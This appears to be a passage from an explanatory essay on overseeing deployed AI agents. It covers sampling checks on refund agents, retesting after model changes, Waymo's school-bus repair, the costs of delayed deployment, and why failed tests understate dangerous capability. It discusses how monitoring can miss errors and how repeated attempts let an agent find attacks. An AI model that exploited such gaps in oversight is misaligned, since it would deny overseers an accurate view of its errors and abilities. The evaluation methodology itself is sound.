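After launch, the shop can check a random 50 of each day's 1,000 refunds for $100. If a change in the agent raises its failure rate from 0.2% to 2%, the 3/n rule implies that the shop needs to check about 150 refunds for a 95% chance of seeing an error, which takes three days. By then, the agent will have made about 60 errors, costing $30,000. A larger sample for the first few days after any known change would therefore be worth the money. Complaints are a poor substitute for random checks, because customers who get too much money seldom complain.

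A trial result applies only to the model and harness the shop tested, since a new harness alone can turn a good agent into a poor one. Waymo assesses each new version of its software and hardware before release. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of the work by Rabanser and colleagues, also recommends repeating tests at regular intervals to catch unnoticed declines in performance. When the supplier changes the model, the shop can replay its old requests to see which decisions differ. It also needs new requests, because the supplier may have tuned the agent on the old ones. The shop can still use earlier results as a prior, but with much less weight.

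A repair needs testing too. US regulators had documented Waymo cars driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, which almost any driver knows not to do. Waymo said that its corrective software was fully in place by 17 November 2025. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that a year later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the repair, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. If the reports are accurate, the repair did not end the problem, but we can't tell from them how much it helped, because Waymo was also driving much more. Its total mileage grew from 170 million miles in December 2025 to 270 million by the end of June.

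### The cost of waiting

Delaying deployment causes harm when people make more mistakes than the machine. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that autonomous cars in widespread use would travel more, learn faster and become safer sooner. Waymo estimates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If people would otherwise have driven those miles, keeping the cars off the road until they were perfect would have led to roughly that many more injury crashes.

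The same can be true of refunds. Suppose that a clerk spends $4 of working time on each request and gets 1% of them wrong, while the agent gets 0.6% wrong and costs almost nothing to run:

| Arrangement | Work or checking | Errors | Total per refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | $4 | $5 | $9 |
| Agent, unchecked | $0 | $3 | $3 |
| Agent, every refund checked | $2 | $0 | $2 |

The agent fails the shop's 0.4% limit, but keeping the clerk until a better agent is available would cost $7 more per refund than using this agent with checks. Even if the checks missed one error in ten, using the agent with checks would cost only $2.30 per refund.

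This argument supports deploying an agent early, but not leaving it unsupervised. There is a stronger case for removing the supervisor from self-driving cars, because a person can't stay alert behind the wheel for hours with nothing to do, whereas a refund can wait until someone has reviewed it. Comparing an agent with people also requires knowing how often people fail at the same work, which many firms have never measured. A lower average cost does not justify a small chance of ruin, unless a human clerk poses a similar risk.

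### Failing at simple tasks and being harmless

People can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that an agent couldn't do anything dangerous because it bungled a refund. A shop needs every attempt to succeed, which is what pass^k measures. Someone who wants to break into a computer network may need only one success and can ignore the failures, so pass@k is the relevant measure. An agent that succeeded in only 5% of attempts would be useless for handling refunds, but one that finds a working attack at that rate has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 59 attempts.

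Kapoor and colleagues note that benchmarks have small budgets, so they can understate what an agent can do at its best. A determined user can spend more, and can step in to solve a CAPTCHA or restart a crashed program. The researchers cite Anthropic's use of agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser, and an experiment costing about $20,000 in which Claude agents wrote a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run) that could compile the core of the Linux operating system. In their own experiment, the agent that lost track of its login details still got its app into the App Store, and they advised app stores to prepare for large amounts of automated spam.

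Failed tests are also weaker evidence of inability than they seem. If an agent fails at a dangerous task in all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%. At that rate, another 20 attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time. Evaluators who want to rule out a dangerous ability therefore need many attempts, a good harness, and people to remove incidental obstacles.

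An agent's unreliability offers some protection when an attacker can't try again, for example because the first failed attempt alerts the defenders. If a plan has 20 steps that must all work the first time, an agent that succeeds at 90% of steps will complete the plan only 12% of the time. But this protection depends on the defenders noticing failures, and it shrinks as agents become more reliable at the simple steps they still get wrong today.
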